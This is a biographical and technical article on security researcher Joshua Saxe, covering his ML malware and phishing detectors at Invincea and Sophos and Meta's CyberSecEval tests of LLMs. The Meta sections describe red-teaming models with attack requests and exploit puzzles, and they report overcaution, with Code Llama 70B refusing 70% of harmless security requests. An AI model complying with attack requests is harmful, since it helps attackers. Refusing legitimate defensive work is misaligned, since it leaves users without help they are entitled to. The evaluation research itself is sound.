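# Joshua Saxe: a career in security machine learning, from Invincea and Sophos to Meta and Abundant Security

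## Early work and malware research at Invincea, to 2016

Joshua Saxe is an American computer security researcher who has applied machine learning to security since about 2008. He worked at the technology firm Applied Minds and the security start-up Invincea, became chief scientist of the antivirus company Sophos, and then led security work on large language models at Meta. He left Meta in February 2026 to co-found a company.

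Most public information about Saxe's early years comes from him or from biographies published by employers and conferences. In *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)*, Saxe (2026) says he is self-taught, has a graduate degree in the humanities, and lives and works in Kansas. Stackforce's *Joshua Saxe*, a career profile on a talent-search site, gives the fullest set of dates. It lists his first job as a software engineer at Neuraliq, starting in January 2007, where he built the data visualisation for a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers so defenders can study them. According to the profile, he moved to Applied Minds in Glendale, California, in September 2008, to Invincea in December 2011, to Sophos (which had bought Invincea) in March 2017, and to Meta in August 2022.

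Saxe's years at Applied Minds are the least documented of his career. A biography in Two Six Technologies' 2014 announcement, *Invincea Labs to Give Two Presentations at Black Hat*, credits him with a two-year project that analysed and visualised social networks in social media data for cybersecurity. The biography printed with Saxe (2025), *Burning questions in AI security*, describes his work in the same period as machine learning security research. His list of publications begins in 2012, after he moved to Invincea.

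Invincea sold software to protect the laptops and desktops on a company's network. By 2015 it had about 80 staff, and its research arm, Invincea Labs, had about 40 researchers, eight of them in the data science team.

### Signatures, features and false alarms

When Saxe arrived, antivirus products relied mainly on signatures. A signature is a rule, written by an analyst or generated by a program, that recognises known malware (harmful software) by a fixed pattern, typically a sequence of bytes in the file. Berlin, Slater and Saxe (2015) wrote in *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* that well-made signatures raise almost no false alarms and catch 90% or more of common malware. But an attacker who alters a little source code, or just uses a different compiler, gets a file that does the same thing with different bytes, which the signature misses.

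Machine learning replaces the fixed pattern with features, measured properties of a file that a model takes as input. Saxe illustrated this with two features, file size and degree of compression, in *Why security data science matters and how it's different*, his slides for the 2015 Black Hat security conference. Each file becomes a point on a chart, two malware families form two clouds of points, and the algorithm searches for a good boundary between them. A new variant can then fall on the correct side of the boundary even if no analyst has seen its bytes before. Real detectors do the same with thousands or millions of features.

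Such a detector's performance has two main measures, the detection rate (the share of malicious files it flags) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless files, or "benignware", it wrongly flags). Neither rate is very informative without the other. Berlin and Saxe (2016), in *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, pointed out that a vendor can inflate the detection rate in a demonstration by setting the detector more aggressively than any customer could tolerate in daily use.

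A customer's experience also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of malware among the files the detector scans. In the 2015 slides, Saxe used one of his own team's systems as a cautionary example. It had a detection rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 0.4%. The table applies those rates to a million files.

| Malware among all files | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged | False alarms as a share of all alarms |
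|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,500 | 3,960 | 34.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 750 | 3,996 | 84.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 75 | 4,000 | 98.2% |

Saxe gave the shares as 34%, 84% and 98%. The detector is the same in all three rows and the number of harmless files barely changes, so false alarms stay at about 4,000 while real detections shrink a hundredfold. In the last row, an analyst would open more than 50 alarms to find one piece of malware. Saxe advised measuring detectors at extremely low false positive rates, collecting huge numbers of benign files to make that measurement meaningful, and choosing models that produce accurate probabilities. He also wanted detectors to show their evidence, since an analyst told of a network breach needs something to follow up.

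### Linking malware by shared code

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded much of the early work at Invincea Labs. Its Cyber Genome Program was a four-year, $43 million effort, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA* (2010). The program's aims included building lineage trees for software, to show which programs descend from which and who might have written them. Black Hat's conference biography, *Joshua Saxe* (2013), lists Saxe as technical lead on Invincea Labs' part of the program. A year later he was its principal investigator.

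Such trees are useful because malware authors reuse their work, so much of an analyst's work on an older sample also applies to its newer relatives. But malware authors also disguise their files, and each method of detecting related files fails against some disguise. In *A Scalable, Ensemble Approach for Building and Visualizing Code-Sharing Networks*, Saxe (2014) therefore compared samples on four features: their readable text, their icons and other images, the header data that describes each file to Windows, and the system calls each program makes when it runs. A match on any of the four could link two samples, so a malware author would have to disguise all of them to avoid a link.

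Within each of the four, the system gave rare features more weight, because two files that share an odd string are more likely to be related than two that share a common one. This required counting how often each feature occurred. Saxe estimated that 30 million samples would contain 5.1 billion distinct strings, too many to count exactly, so the system kept approximate counts in a 32-megabyte table. Comparing every pair of files was also impractical, since two million samples make about two trillion pairs. The system instead reduced each file's features to a short sequence of bits, so that the number of differing bits between two files could be used to estimate how much they share.

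The method grouped the files perfectly in 10 of 21 tests on 10,000 carefully labelled samples. Its precision was 1.0 in all 21, so its mistakes in the other 11 were probably failures to group related files together. It scored about twice as well as ssdeep, a common tool that compares files byte by byte. Saxe's team had also run the method on two million samples. By Invincea Labs' own account, a test team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ranked it above four competing methods.

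Cynomix made this research available to analysts. Saxe's colleague Giacomo Bergamo led the platform and presented it at Black Hat in August 2014. It showed a sample's place in a "social network" of millions of others and listed the sample's probable functions, which came from a separate project, CrowdSource. It also automatically generated signatures in the widely used Yara format, so that users could block a new malware family before antivirus companies did.

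### CrowdSource

At Black Hat, Saxe (2013) announced CrowdSource, a tool that would infer a program's capabilities from millions of technical documents and cite the documents behind each inference. It automated the web search that analysts usually do when they find an unfamiliar function name in a malware file. DARPA funded it through the Cyber Fast Track programme. Threatpost named the rest of the team as Kristina Blokhin, Rafael Turner, Nathan Goldschmidt and Jose Nazario.

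The full method is in Saxe, Turner and Blokhin (2016), in *CrowdSource*, the online version of a 2014 conference paper. The raw material was more than 16 million questions and answers from StackExchange, a network of sites where programmers help each other. For each capability of interest, say taking screenshots, the user writes a search query that retrieves posts on that subject. The system then estimates how strongly each term in those posts points to the capability:

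$$P(\text{capability} \mid \text{term}) = \frac{n_c + 10}{n + 100}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of times the term occurs in posts about the capability and $n$ is the number of times it occurs anywhere. The added constants pull the probabilities of rare terms towards 10%, so that one chance appearance doesn't count as strong evidence. "PRIVMSG", a command in the chat protocol IRC, occurs almost only in posts about IRC, so it gets a high probability.

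To examine a malware file, CrowdSource extracts its readable strings, splits them into terms and combines the evidence by a rule known as a noisy-OR:

$$P(\text{capability}) = 1 - \prod_j \bigl(1 - P(\text{capability} \mid \text{term}_j)\bigr)$$

In the paper's example, three terms indicate IRC with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which combine to give 1 − (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.955. Under this rule, a term can raise the probability but never lower it. Twenty irrelevant terms at 10% each would combine to give 88%, which is one plausible source of false detections.

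For the test, the team took apart 1,457 malware files by hand and recorded which of 14 capabilities each one had. The average f-score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are right) with recall (the share of real capabilities found), was 0.86. Processing a typical file took about 200 milliseconds.

Several choices in the test favored the system. It works only on unpacked files, whose author has not compressed or scrambled the contents, and the team removed all others. Proving that a piece of malware lacks a capability is very hard, so the team used 377 harmless Windows XP programs as negative examples. Telling these programs from malware with a webcam function, for example, may be easier than telling apart malware with and without one. The team also calculated precision as if half of all files had the capability in question. They called this assumption neutral and acknowledged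 that it might not be realistic. For a rare capability, precision would fall, by the same arithmetic as in the table above.

Saxe wrote in the 2015 slides that the approach sometimes gave good results and that its detections were "still somewhat noisy" but good enough for practitioners to adopt. Two government agencies were using it by then. The open-source release planned for October 2013 had become freeware on Invincea's website by the time of the paper.

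### The 2015 neural network detector

CrowdSource and Cynomix helped people understand files they already knew were malicious. Saxe's best-known work from Invincea addresses whether a file is malicious in the first place. He did it with Konstantin Berlin, a colleague at Invincea Labs, and in *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features* (2015) they state that they contributed equally. Berlin was first author of the 2016 paper on testing and of the 2015 study of Windows audit logs, which detected 83% of malware from its behaviour at a 0.1% false positive rate. Patent Leaderboard's *Joshua Daniel Saxe* lists Berlin as co-inventor on a machine-learning malware detection patent issued in June 2017.

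The detector reads a Windows program without running it and turns it into 1,024 numbers, in four groups of 256.

The most original group is the byte-entropy histogram. Entropy measures how unpredictable a stretch of data is. For bytes, it ranges from 0 bits, when one value repeats throughout, to 8 bits, when all 256 values are equally common. The program slides a 1,024-byte window along the file in steps of 256 bytes and computes the entropy of each window. It then pairs every byte in the window with that entropy and counts the pairs in a 16-by-16 grid, with ranges of byte value on one side and ranges of entropy on the other. The grid's 256 counts describe the file's contents in context, since a byte value is counted in one cell when it appears among program instructions and in another when it appears in compressed data.

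A second group records which outside functions the program calls. A hash function, which turns any text into a number, assigns each library and function name to one of 256 counters. The third group treats the numerical fields in the file's header in much the same way. The last group covers readable strings. *Learning from Context* (2019), a later paper with a similar design, describes a 16-by-16 grid that sorts strings by hash and by the logarithm of their length. With so few slots, unrelated items sometimes share one. Saxe and Berlin found that limiting the slots reduced accuracy only slightly and saved a great deal of memory and time.

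The 1,024 numbers pass through two hidden layers of 1,024 units each to a single output between 0 and 1. A technique called dropout, which randomly switches off some of the units at each training step, stops the network from relying on a few features peculiar to the training files. Training took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

That output is a score, and a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of malware. To get a probability, Saxe and Berlin estimated from test data how often each score $s$ occurs among malicious files, $p(s \mid m)$, and among benign ones, $p(s \mid b)$. Bayes' rule then brings in the base rate $P(m)$:

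$$P(m \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid m)\,P(m)}{p(s \mid m)\,P(m) + p(s \mid b)\,(1 - P(m))}$$

Suppose a score is 1,000 times as common among malware as among benignware. A file with that score has a 91% probability of being malware if one file in 100 is malicious, and a 50% probability if one in 1,000 is. This calculation builds the lesson of the false-alarm table into the product, but its accuracy depends on the operator's guess at the base rate, which nobody knows exactly for a given network.

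### What the detector achieved

The dataset held 431,926 files, 350,016 of them malware and 81,910 benign, and most of the benign files came from Invincea's customers. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that ran each file through about 55 antivirus engines. Saxe and Berlin counted a file as malware if at least 30% of the engines flagged it and as benign if none did, and discarded the rest. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it removes files on which the engines disagree, which are likely to be hard to classify.

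They split the files at random into four parts, trained on three and tested on the fourth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. All detection rates below are at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Features used | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Imported functions only | 22.8% |
| Byte-entropy histogram only | 61.1% |
| Strings only | 68.8% |
| Header data only | 86.7% |
| All four, random split | 95.2% |
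| All four, time split | 67.7% |

With about 20,500 benign files in each part, a 0.1% false positive rate means about 20 files were wrongly flagged. By the statistics Berlin and Saxe set out a year later, an estimate based on that many files is accurate to within roughly half its value in either direction. The 2015 slides also include a claim of about 75% detection at a 0.01% false positive rate. That rate corresponds to only about eight wrongly flagged files in the whole dataset, so the claim deserves much less weight.

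To estimate how many false alarms a 0.1% false positive rate would produce each day, they counted the never-before-seen programs that ran on customers' machines. The average was about five per computer per day, so 1,000 computers would produce about 5,000 new files and five false alarms a day. Several days of testing on live data gave a similar figure. Some of the top false positives were antivirus installers and dubious tools that Invincea's own developers used. A security team can handle five alarms a day, but if one new file in 1,000 were malicious, about half of all alarms would still be false.

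### The time split

The last row of the table comes from a different test, a time-split test, which trains a model on older samples and evaluates it on newer ones. Saxe and Berlin sorted files by compile timestamp, the build date recorded in a program's header. They trained on files from before July 31, 2014, tested on files from the following year, and dropped any with dates before 2000 or in the future. Detection fell from 95.2% to 67.7%. It approached 100% only at a false positive rate of 1%, or about 50 false alarms a day per 1,000 computers.

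Saxe and Berlin explained that most distinct malware files are automatically generated copies of a few designs, so a random split puts near-twins in both the training and the test data. The 95.2% therefore measures how well the detector recognises new copies of malware whose relatives it has seen. That is useful, since such copies make up most of the malware in circulation and defeat signatures. But the figure is far too high as an estimate of performance against new tools, and the slides overstated the random-split results by presenting them as a model of "zero-day" detection, the detection of malware nobody has seen before. The 67.7% is a better guide to that, though it describes a detector left without updates for up to a year. Saxe and Berlin concluded that the network needs frequent retraining, which takes little compute.

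The lower figure is also open to doubt, because it relies on compile timestamps, which anyone can forge. Saxe and Berlin argued that malware authors have little motive to do so, but Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, cite documented timestamp manipulation by more than a dozen named attacker groups. They also compared the timestamps in nearly 2.9 million newer files with the dates on which VirusTotal first received them. They found substantial disagreement in both benign and malicious files, partly because some ordinary build systems write arbitrary dates. Wrong dates in the 2015 data would have put some new files into the training set and some old ones into the test set. Both errors make the test easier, so the true drop may have been larger.

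Later work supports the general lesson. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) identifies two biases that undermine a large share of published detection results: training on files newer than the test files, and testing on an unrealistic mix of malicious and benign files. Newer detectors also still lose accuracy over time. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a classifier built on a standard feature set fell from 0.948 to 0.905 on a combined accuracy score as the test files became about 18 months newer.

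Berlin and Saxe proposed a cleaner test in their 2016 paper. The tester cuts the detector off from updates for several months, for example 100 days, then collects newly appeared files and runs the detector on them. The test does not rely on compile timestamps, the vendor cannot have blacklisted the files in advance, and antivirus engines have had time to settle on correct labels. They calculated that such a test needs about 10,000 malicious files and about a million benign ones to measure the very low false positive rates that matter in practice. Smaller tests tend to make the product look better than it is, because a sample with few benign files will often contain none of the rare ones that trigger a false alarm. They checked this on their 2015 detector, which looked better on a smaller set of files than on 1.3 million. They did not report trying the time-delay test itself.

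## Sophos and the book Malware Data Science, 2017 to 2022

On February 8, 2017, the British security company Sophos announced a deal to buy Invincea for $100 million in cash plus a $20 million earn-out (Sophos, 2017). eWeek's *Security Vendor Invincea Acquired by Sophos in $120M Deal* (2017) explained that the earn-out was an extra payment that depended on Invincea reaching a certain revenue. Investors had put $41 million into Invincea since 2009. Sophos mainly wanted Invincea's neural network. In a post about the purchase, it credited the algorithms to the data scientists who had worked on DARPA's Cyber Genome project at Invincea Labs and praised their "Bayesian calibration", presumably the base-rate correction in Saxe and Berlin's 2015 detector.

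The sale did not include Invincea Labs, which Invincea had managed separately since 2012 and split off before the deal. The Labs later became Two Six Labs, now Two Six Technologies. This is why Saxe's biographies name different employers for the same work. His 2015 slides list his employer as Invincea Labs, and his 2017 paper with Berlin lists it as Invincea Inc. Sophos's staff profile mentions his DARPA projects but not the Labs.

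Saxe joined Sophos as chief data scientist and later became chief scientist, leading the Sophos AI team. According to the author biography in *Malware Data Science* (Saxe and Sanders, 2018), he was a principal inventor of Sophos's neural network malware detector, which protected tens of millions of customers. The team also had its own detector for malicious web addresses and used data from Sophos's email service for research on phishing. In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Saxe posted a tweet that led to a volunteer security organisation, which had more than 4,000 members within four months, according to Sophos AI.

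### eXpose

Saxe and Berlin (2017) published their next detector, *eXpose*, in the month of the sale. People had to choose which file properties the 2015 network measured. Saxe and Berlin argued that machine learning built this way took about as much work to maintain as signatures, because engineers had to keep adjusting the features as attacks changed. eXpose learns its features from the raw text of web addresses, file paths and registry keys, the named entries in which Windows stores its settings.

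The program first pads or cuts each string to 200 characters. It cuts from the beginning, so a very long web address can lose its domain name. A lookup table then replaces each character with 32 numbers, called its embedding, so the string becomes a 200-by-32 grid. Training adjusts these numbers, and characters that play similar roles end up with similar embeddings. Capital letters, for example, clustered together.

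Next, filters slide along the grid. A filter is a pattern of weights that covers two, three, four or five characters at a time, and eXpose has 256 filters of each width. A filter $f$ of width $k$ produces one feature:

$$h_f = \sum_i \max\Bigl(0,\; b_f + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} w_{f,j}\cdot x_{i+j}\Bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the character at position $i$, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The inner sum measures how well the text at one position matches the pattern. Negative results count as zero, and the outer sum adds the matches along the whole string. The four widths together give 1,024 features, which pass through a layer of 1,024 units to produce a single score.

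Older detectors often count n-grams, which are exact runs of n characters, so one that counts five-character runs counts "login" and "log1n" as different strings. A filter that responds to "login" can also respond, less strongly, to "log1n".

For the main test, Saxe and Berlin took 19 million web addresses from about two months of VirusTotal data. They labelled the addresses as they had labelled files in 2015, except that they now counted an address as malicious if at least five of 59 antivirus engines flagged it. They trained on one period and tested on another. For comparison, they gave the same kind of classifier either n-grams or hand-made features, such as the address's length and number of dots. The columns give detection rates at three false positive rates.

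| Input and method | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses, eXpose | 77% | 84% | 92% |
| Web addresses, n-grams | 76% | 78% | 84% |
| Web addresses, hand-made features | 74% | 78% | 84% |
| Registry keys, eXpose | 51% | 62% | 86% |
| Registry keys, n-grams | 11% | 49% | 72% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the six-point gain on web addresses means detecting about 38,000 more of the 641,228 malicious addresses in the test. At 0.01%, which Saxe and Berlin also considered realistic for deployment, the gain over n-grams is only one point. The stricter rate matters for web traffic because if a company's staff open 100,000 harmless addresses a day, a detector will raise about 100 false alarms at 0.1% and 10 at 0.01%.

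The comparison may also overstate eXpose's advantage, since both rival methods compressed a huge number of possible features into 1,024 counters. Saxe and Berlin tried the n-gram model with 512 and 2,048 counters and got worse results, but they acknowledged that more tuning might improve it. The registry-key results rely on weaker labels. A key counted as malicious if only malware wrote to it, and most keys appeared just once in the data, so chance determined many of the labels.

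### Hillary Sanders and the problem of training data

The addresses in the eXpose test all came from VirusTotal, and a customer's web traffic may look quite different. Hillary Sanders, a data scientist at Sophos, studied how much such differences matter. She later led the team that built the frameworks behind Sophos's deep learning models, according to the biography in her book with Saxe. At Black Hat in July 2017, she said that the accuracy figures security researchers claim are always wrong and almost always too optimistic, as Sophos's own news site, Naked Security, reported in *Garbage in, garbage out* (2017).

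In the accompanying paper, *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2017), Sanders and Saxe trained an eXpose-type network three times, each time on about 10 million addresses from January 2017. The first set came from VirusTotal and the second from Sophos's internal data. The third combined ordinary pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with known phishing pages from the site PhishTank. They then tested each model on later addresses from all three sources.

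The Sophos model did best on Sophos data and poorly on Common Crawl. The VirusTotal model did far better on sources it wasn't trained on. Sanders and Saxe suggested that harmless addresses on VirusTotal tend to look more suspicious than harmless addresses elsewhere, so a model trained on them learns a finer distinction between harmless and malicious. A fourth model, trained on a third of each set, came close to the best result on every source and sometimes beat it. They concluded that even a company with access to all its customers' past traffic might benefit from adding outside data.

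Some of the differences have other causes. The third training set had only about 18,000 malicious addresses, against 400,000 in each of the others, and each source used different criteria for what was malicious. The VirusTotal model's score on its own test data dropped sharply, almost entirely because antivirus vendors had changed their labels for one popular domain. Still, the experiment is a good reason to read eXpose's 84% as a figure for VirusTotal data only. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) warned that subtle methodological errors still make security models look better than they are and can leave them unfit for practical use.

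### Web pages and phishing emails

A web page gives a detector much more to work with than its address does, but attackers often hide a few lines of malicious code in a long and otherwise harmless page. Saxe, Sanders, Richard Harang and Cody Wild built a detector for this problem, which they describe in *A Deep Learning Approach to Fast, Format-Agnostic Detection of Malicious Web Content* (2018). The program splits the page's source into words and symbols, divides them into 16 equal chunks, and summarises each chunk in 1,024 counters. It then averages the summaries of neighbouring chunks to get summaries of eighths, quarters, halves and the whole page, 31 summaries in all.

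One small network, the "inspector", examines all 31 with the same weights. For each of its 1,024 outputs, the system keeps the highest value from any part of the page, so a long page doesn't dilute a strong signal from one chunk. A second network makes the final decision. The system never runs the page's code or fully parses it, which saves time and gives attackers less software to exploit. It handled more than 100 pages a second on ordinary hardware.

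The team trained it on VirusTotal pages from 2017 and tested it on pages that first appeared in the two months after the training period. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it detected 97.2% of malicious pages (the paper's abstract gives 97.5%), compared with 95.2% and 95.4% for two strong models that analyzed only the page as a whole. When the team removed the larger summaries and kept only the 16 chunks, detection fell to 93.4%.

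These figures depend heavily on the mix of attacks. About 40% of the malicious pages were tagged as a single malware family, Ramnit, and the system caught 99.5% of those. Phishing pages made up only 0.5% of the malicious set, and the system caught 89.5% of them. The team also manually inspected the 20 highest-scoring pages that no vendor had flagged. They judged 13 malicious or unwanted, which suggests that the system could find attacks the vendors had missed. However, the paper's breakdown covers only 11 of the 13, and three of those were warning pages from web filters, which were not themselves malicious.

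Phishing emails can be even harder to detect, because a hand-written message asking an employee to make a payment may contain no link or code. *CATBERT* (Lee, Saxe and Harang, 2020) starts from BERT, a language model that Google trained to predict missing words in a huge amount of text. DistilBERT, a smaller version, has six Transformer blocks, which are layers that interpret each word in light of the words around it. CatBERT keeps three of these blocks and replaces the rest with much simpler layers. It also uses a few facts from the email's header: whether the sender and recipient share a domain, and how many people the message went to.

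They trained and tested it on 4.2 million emails, using the newer ones for the test. The table gives detection rates at three false positive rates. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads words in order, and the logistic regression model uses single words and pairs of words.

| Model | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBERT | 38.8% | 68.6% | 86.6% |
| DistilBERT | 27.0% | 62.5% | 82.5% |
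| LSTM | 16.7% | 53.6% | 78.5% |
| Logistic regression | 1.9% | 21.3% | 54.3% |

The paper's abstract reports the results in the 1% column, but a 1% false positive rate would cause too many false alarms in daily use, so the middle column is a better guide. CatBERT's lead over DistilBERT also nearly disappears on the hand-written payment scams that motivated the work. At a 0.1% false positive rate, CatBERT caught 87.5% of them and DistilBERT caught 86.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. CatBERT's clearer advantage is speed, since it takes 79 milliseconds per email on an ordinary processor and DistilBERT takes 130.

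Lee and colleagues also rewrote scam emails with typos and synonyms, such as "P@yment" for "Payment". CatBERT was more robust to these changes than the other models. The substitutions were simple, though, and an attacker who could test messages against the detector would probably find better ones.

### Malware Data Science

No Starch Press published Saxe and Sanders's *Malware Data Science* in September 2018, with a foreword by Invincea's founder, Anup Ghosh. It is a practical course for malware analysts who want to learn data science and for data scientists who want to work on security. Security Boulevard's *Ben’s Book of the Month* (2018) praised it for showing readers how to build their own defences.

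The order of the chapters in *Malware Data Science* is close to the order of Saxe's own research. The first three teach the reader to take malware apart, by examining the file, translating its machine code into readable instructions, and watching it run. Two more cover networks of related malware and shared code. Here the basic measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two files share by the number of different features they have between them:

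$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one file has 80 features, another has 60, and they share 40, they have 100 distinct features in total and the index is 0.4. This measure is simpler than the one in Saxe's 2014 system, which gave rare features more weight. The chapter then shows how to build a search system that finds files related to a new sample.

The second half explains how machine-learning detectors work, how to measure their accuracy and how to build one. Later chapters do the same for neural networks, using Keras, the software library that Saxe and Berlin used for eXpose. The last chapter is about becoming a data scientist.

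### Language models and the state of detection

In 2022, his last year at Sophos, Saxe was also working with large language models (LLMs), neural networks that are trained on large amounts of text and can follow instructions and write text and code. That year, he gave a talk called *GPT-3 and Me* at the BSides Las Vegas conference about using models on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3 for defensive security. CatBERT had needed millions of labelled emails to learn one task, but a user could give GPT-3 a new task by describing it or showing it a few examples.

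His essay *Building the AI-Assisted SOC* discussed the future of the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates a company's security alerts. According to Sophos AI's summary, an AI-assisted SOC would combine products that collect security data from many sources in one place, security settings that software can change, and a "value circuit" between the AI and the interface that analysts use. This would give AI a broader role than scoring individual files or emails.

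Saxe returned to the comparison in a post of January 2, 2026, *On apples, oranges, and classical ML versus LLM security performance*. Classical machine learning here means models trained for a single detection task, like those he built at Invincea and Sophos. As the title implies, the two are hard to rank on one scale. A classical detector has to score millions of items cheaply, with very few false alarms. An LLM costs far more per item but can explain what a suspicious program does, which makes it useful as a second opinion. For example, VirusTotal (2025) reports that its LLM-based tool, Code Insight, disagreed with conventional antivirus engines about some files. A manual review found that 30 of them were false positives from Microsoft's engine, and Microsoft then corrected its signatures.

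LLMs were less reliable when they had to find hidden malicious code themselves. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) built BinaryAudit, a benchmark in which AI agents search compiled programs for backdoors without seeing the source code. In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of the tasks, and the agents raised many false alarms. Stronger models have come out since, so LLMs would probably score higher now.

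In 2017 Saxe and Berlin predicted that the gap between learned and hand-designed features would keep growing. CatBERT's large lead over word counts fits that prediction. The evidence is less clear for executable files, where researchers still use detectors with hand-designed features, such as the one in *AsmRAG* that lost accuracy on newer files. The fine-tuned LLM detector in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) also lost accuracy on newer malware.

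## Testing and protecting language models at Meta, 2022 to 2026

Saxe worked on content moderation at Meta before he worked on security. By his own account, he proposed and started a project to use LLMs for moderation, which grew into an organisation within the company. He then handed his responsibilities to colleagues, had no clear role for about six weeks, and moved to Meta's security organisation when a position opened.

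Saxe got involved with Llama, Meta's family of language models, by reading the Llama team's internal posts and messaging its members about how to start security work. He writes that he and his team used the same approach to get AI protections into smart glasses, WhatsApp and the AI agents in Facebook Groups. The Llama models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download, run and modify them, so Meta had little control over their use after release.

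### Purple Llama and insecure code

Purple Llama is Meta's public collection of safety tests and tools for language models. The name comes from security exercises in which an attacking "red team" and a defending "blue team" work together. The collection's cybersecurity tests, CyberSecEval, first appeared in December 2023. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) examined whether seven models from Meta and OpenAI wrote insecure code and whether they helped with cyberattacks. The paper has 21 authors. Saxe was the contact and one of five equal primary authors, with Manish Bhatt, Sahana Chennabasappa, Cyrus Nikolaidis and Shengye Wan.

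The insecure code test uses a detector whose 189 rules work much like antivirus signatures but look for 50 known types of weakness in source code. The team ran the detector on open-source programs and turned the insecure passages it found into test questions. In one version of the test, the model receives the ten lines before the insecure passage and has to continue the code. In the other, an LLM turns the passage into a written request, and the model has to write a program that meets it. The same detector then checks the model's code.

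On average, the models wrote insecure code in 30% of the tests. Models that were better at coding did so more often, and Bhatt and colleagues speculated that these models had learned more from their training data, including bad coding habits. The 30% figure does not apply to ordinary programming, because every test came from code in which a human programmer had already done something risky.

Scoring code with fixed rules, without running it, also has limits. Bhatt and colleagues checked 50 answers per language by hand and found that 96% of the detector's warnings were correct and that it caught 79% of the insecure answers. With those error rates, a measured rate of 30% insecure answers corresponds to a true rate of about 36%. The rules match risky practices, so they can flag a line that is harmless in context and miss a flaw that no rule describes. The team acknowledged both kinds of error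 and that some models might have seen the test code during training.

Meta later turned the detector into Code Shield, a tool that blocks insecure code as a model writes it. Code Shield and the CyberSecEval code test use the same rules, so a model protected by Code Shield should do very well on the test whether or not its code is safe. Only a test with a different scoring method could measure how much the tool helps.

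### Attack requests and false refusals

The second part of the 2023 suite used 1,000 requests for help with attacks, covering ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Meta's security engineers wrote sentence fragments, which a program combined and an LLM elaborated into the requests. A program first checked each answer for a refusal. If it found none, one Llama model described how the answer might serve an attack, and another judged whether the answer was malicious. The tested models complied with 52% of the requests.

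Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 answers by hand and found that 94% of the answers the automatic judge called harmful were harmful, and that it caught 84% of all the harmful answers. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of malicious coding requests, calls CyberSecEval the longest-running suite of cybersecurity tests for LLMs. It also notes that the first version reported no statistic on agreement between human raters. Agreement matters because many of the requests are ambiguous. For example, network administrators routinely scan their own computers for open services.

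*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) dealt with part of this problem by adding requests that sound malicious but are harmless. The share that a model refuses is its false refusal rate, the counterpart of the false positive rate in Saxe's malware detectors. A model that refused every question about security would never help an attacker, but it would be useless to defenders. Several models refused less than 15% of the harmless requests. Code Llama 70B, which had become much better at turning down malicious requests, refused 70% of the harmless ones.

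Average compliance with the malicious requests had fallen to 28% by spring 2024, but the earlier average came from a different set of models, so the drop doesn't show how much any one model improved. Bhatt and colleagues saw the drop as a sign that the industry was taking the problem more seriously. The 2024 suite also included 500 requests to misuse a code interpreter, which lets an LLM run the programs it writes. Models complied with 35% of those requests.

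### Exploits and Project Naptime

CyberSecEval 2 also tested whether models could exploit software flaws. A program generated most of the puzzles at random, so models could not have memorised the answers. In a buffer overflow puzzle, the model had to supply an input longer than the memory reserved for it, so that the excess overwrote a neighbouring value. A model scored 0.5 for overwriting that value and 1 for replacing it with the right one. Most models scored 0 on these puzzles. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that LLMs of the time were unlikely to disrupt either attack or defence.

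Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, praised the test's random puzzles and objective scoring but challenged how Meta had set it up. A model had to reply with only its answer. It couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that was nearly right, all of which a human researcher would do.

Their own system, Project Naptime, gave models a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs. A model had up to 16 steps in each attempt, and the system checked every solution automatically. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores with one attempt and with 20. To solve a memory corruption puzzle, a model must find an input that crashes the program. Both methods used an extra tool that makes such crashes easier to detect.

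| Puzzles | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, original | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, corrected | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Glazunov and Brand reported an improvement of up to 20 times, from the 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00. Extra attempts explain part of that, but a single Naptime attempt at the buffer overflow puzzles scored far higher than 20 attempts with Meta's prompt. The gain on the memory corruption puzzles was smaller. Some of those puzzles also had an unintended easy solution, because an error check crashed the program whenever it read an unexpected character. The last row gives the scores after Glazunov and Brand removed the check. They agreed with Meta that LLMs were not yet much use to working security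 researchers. Their main worry was that a test like Meta's could fail to detect a breakthrough.

Meta replied a month later in *CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). It acknowledged that its exploit tests gave models no tools and said it planned to explore tools in future work. It still used the original method to test the new Llama 3 405B, which beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22%.

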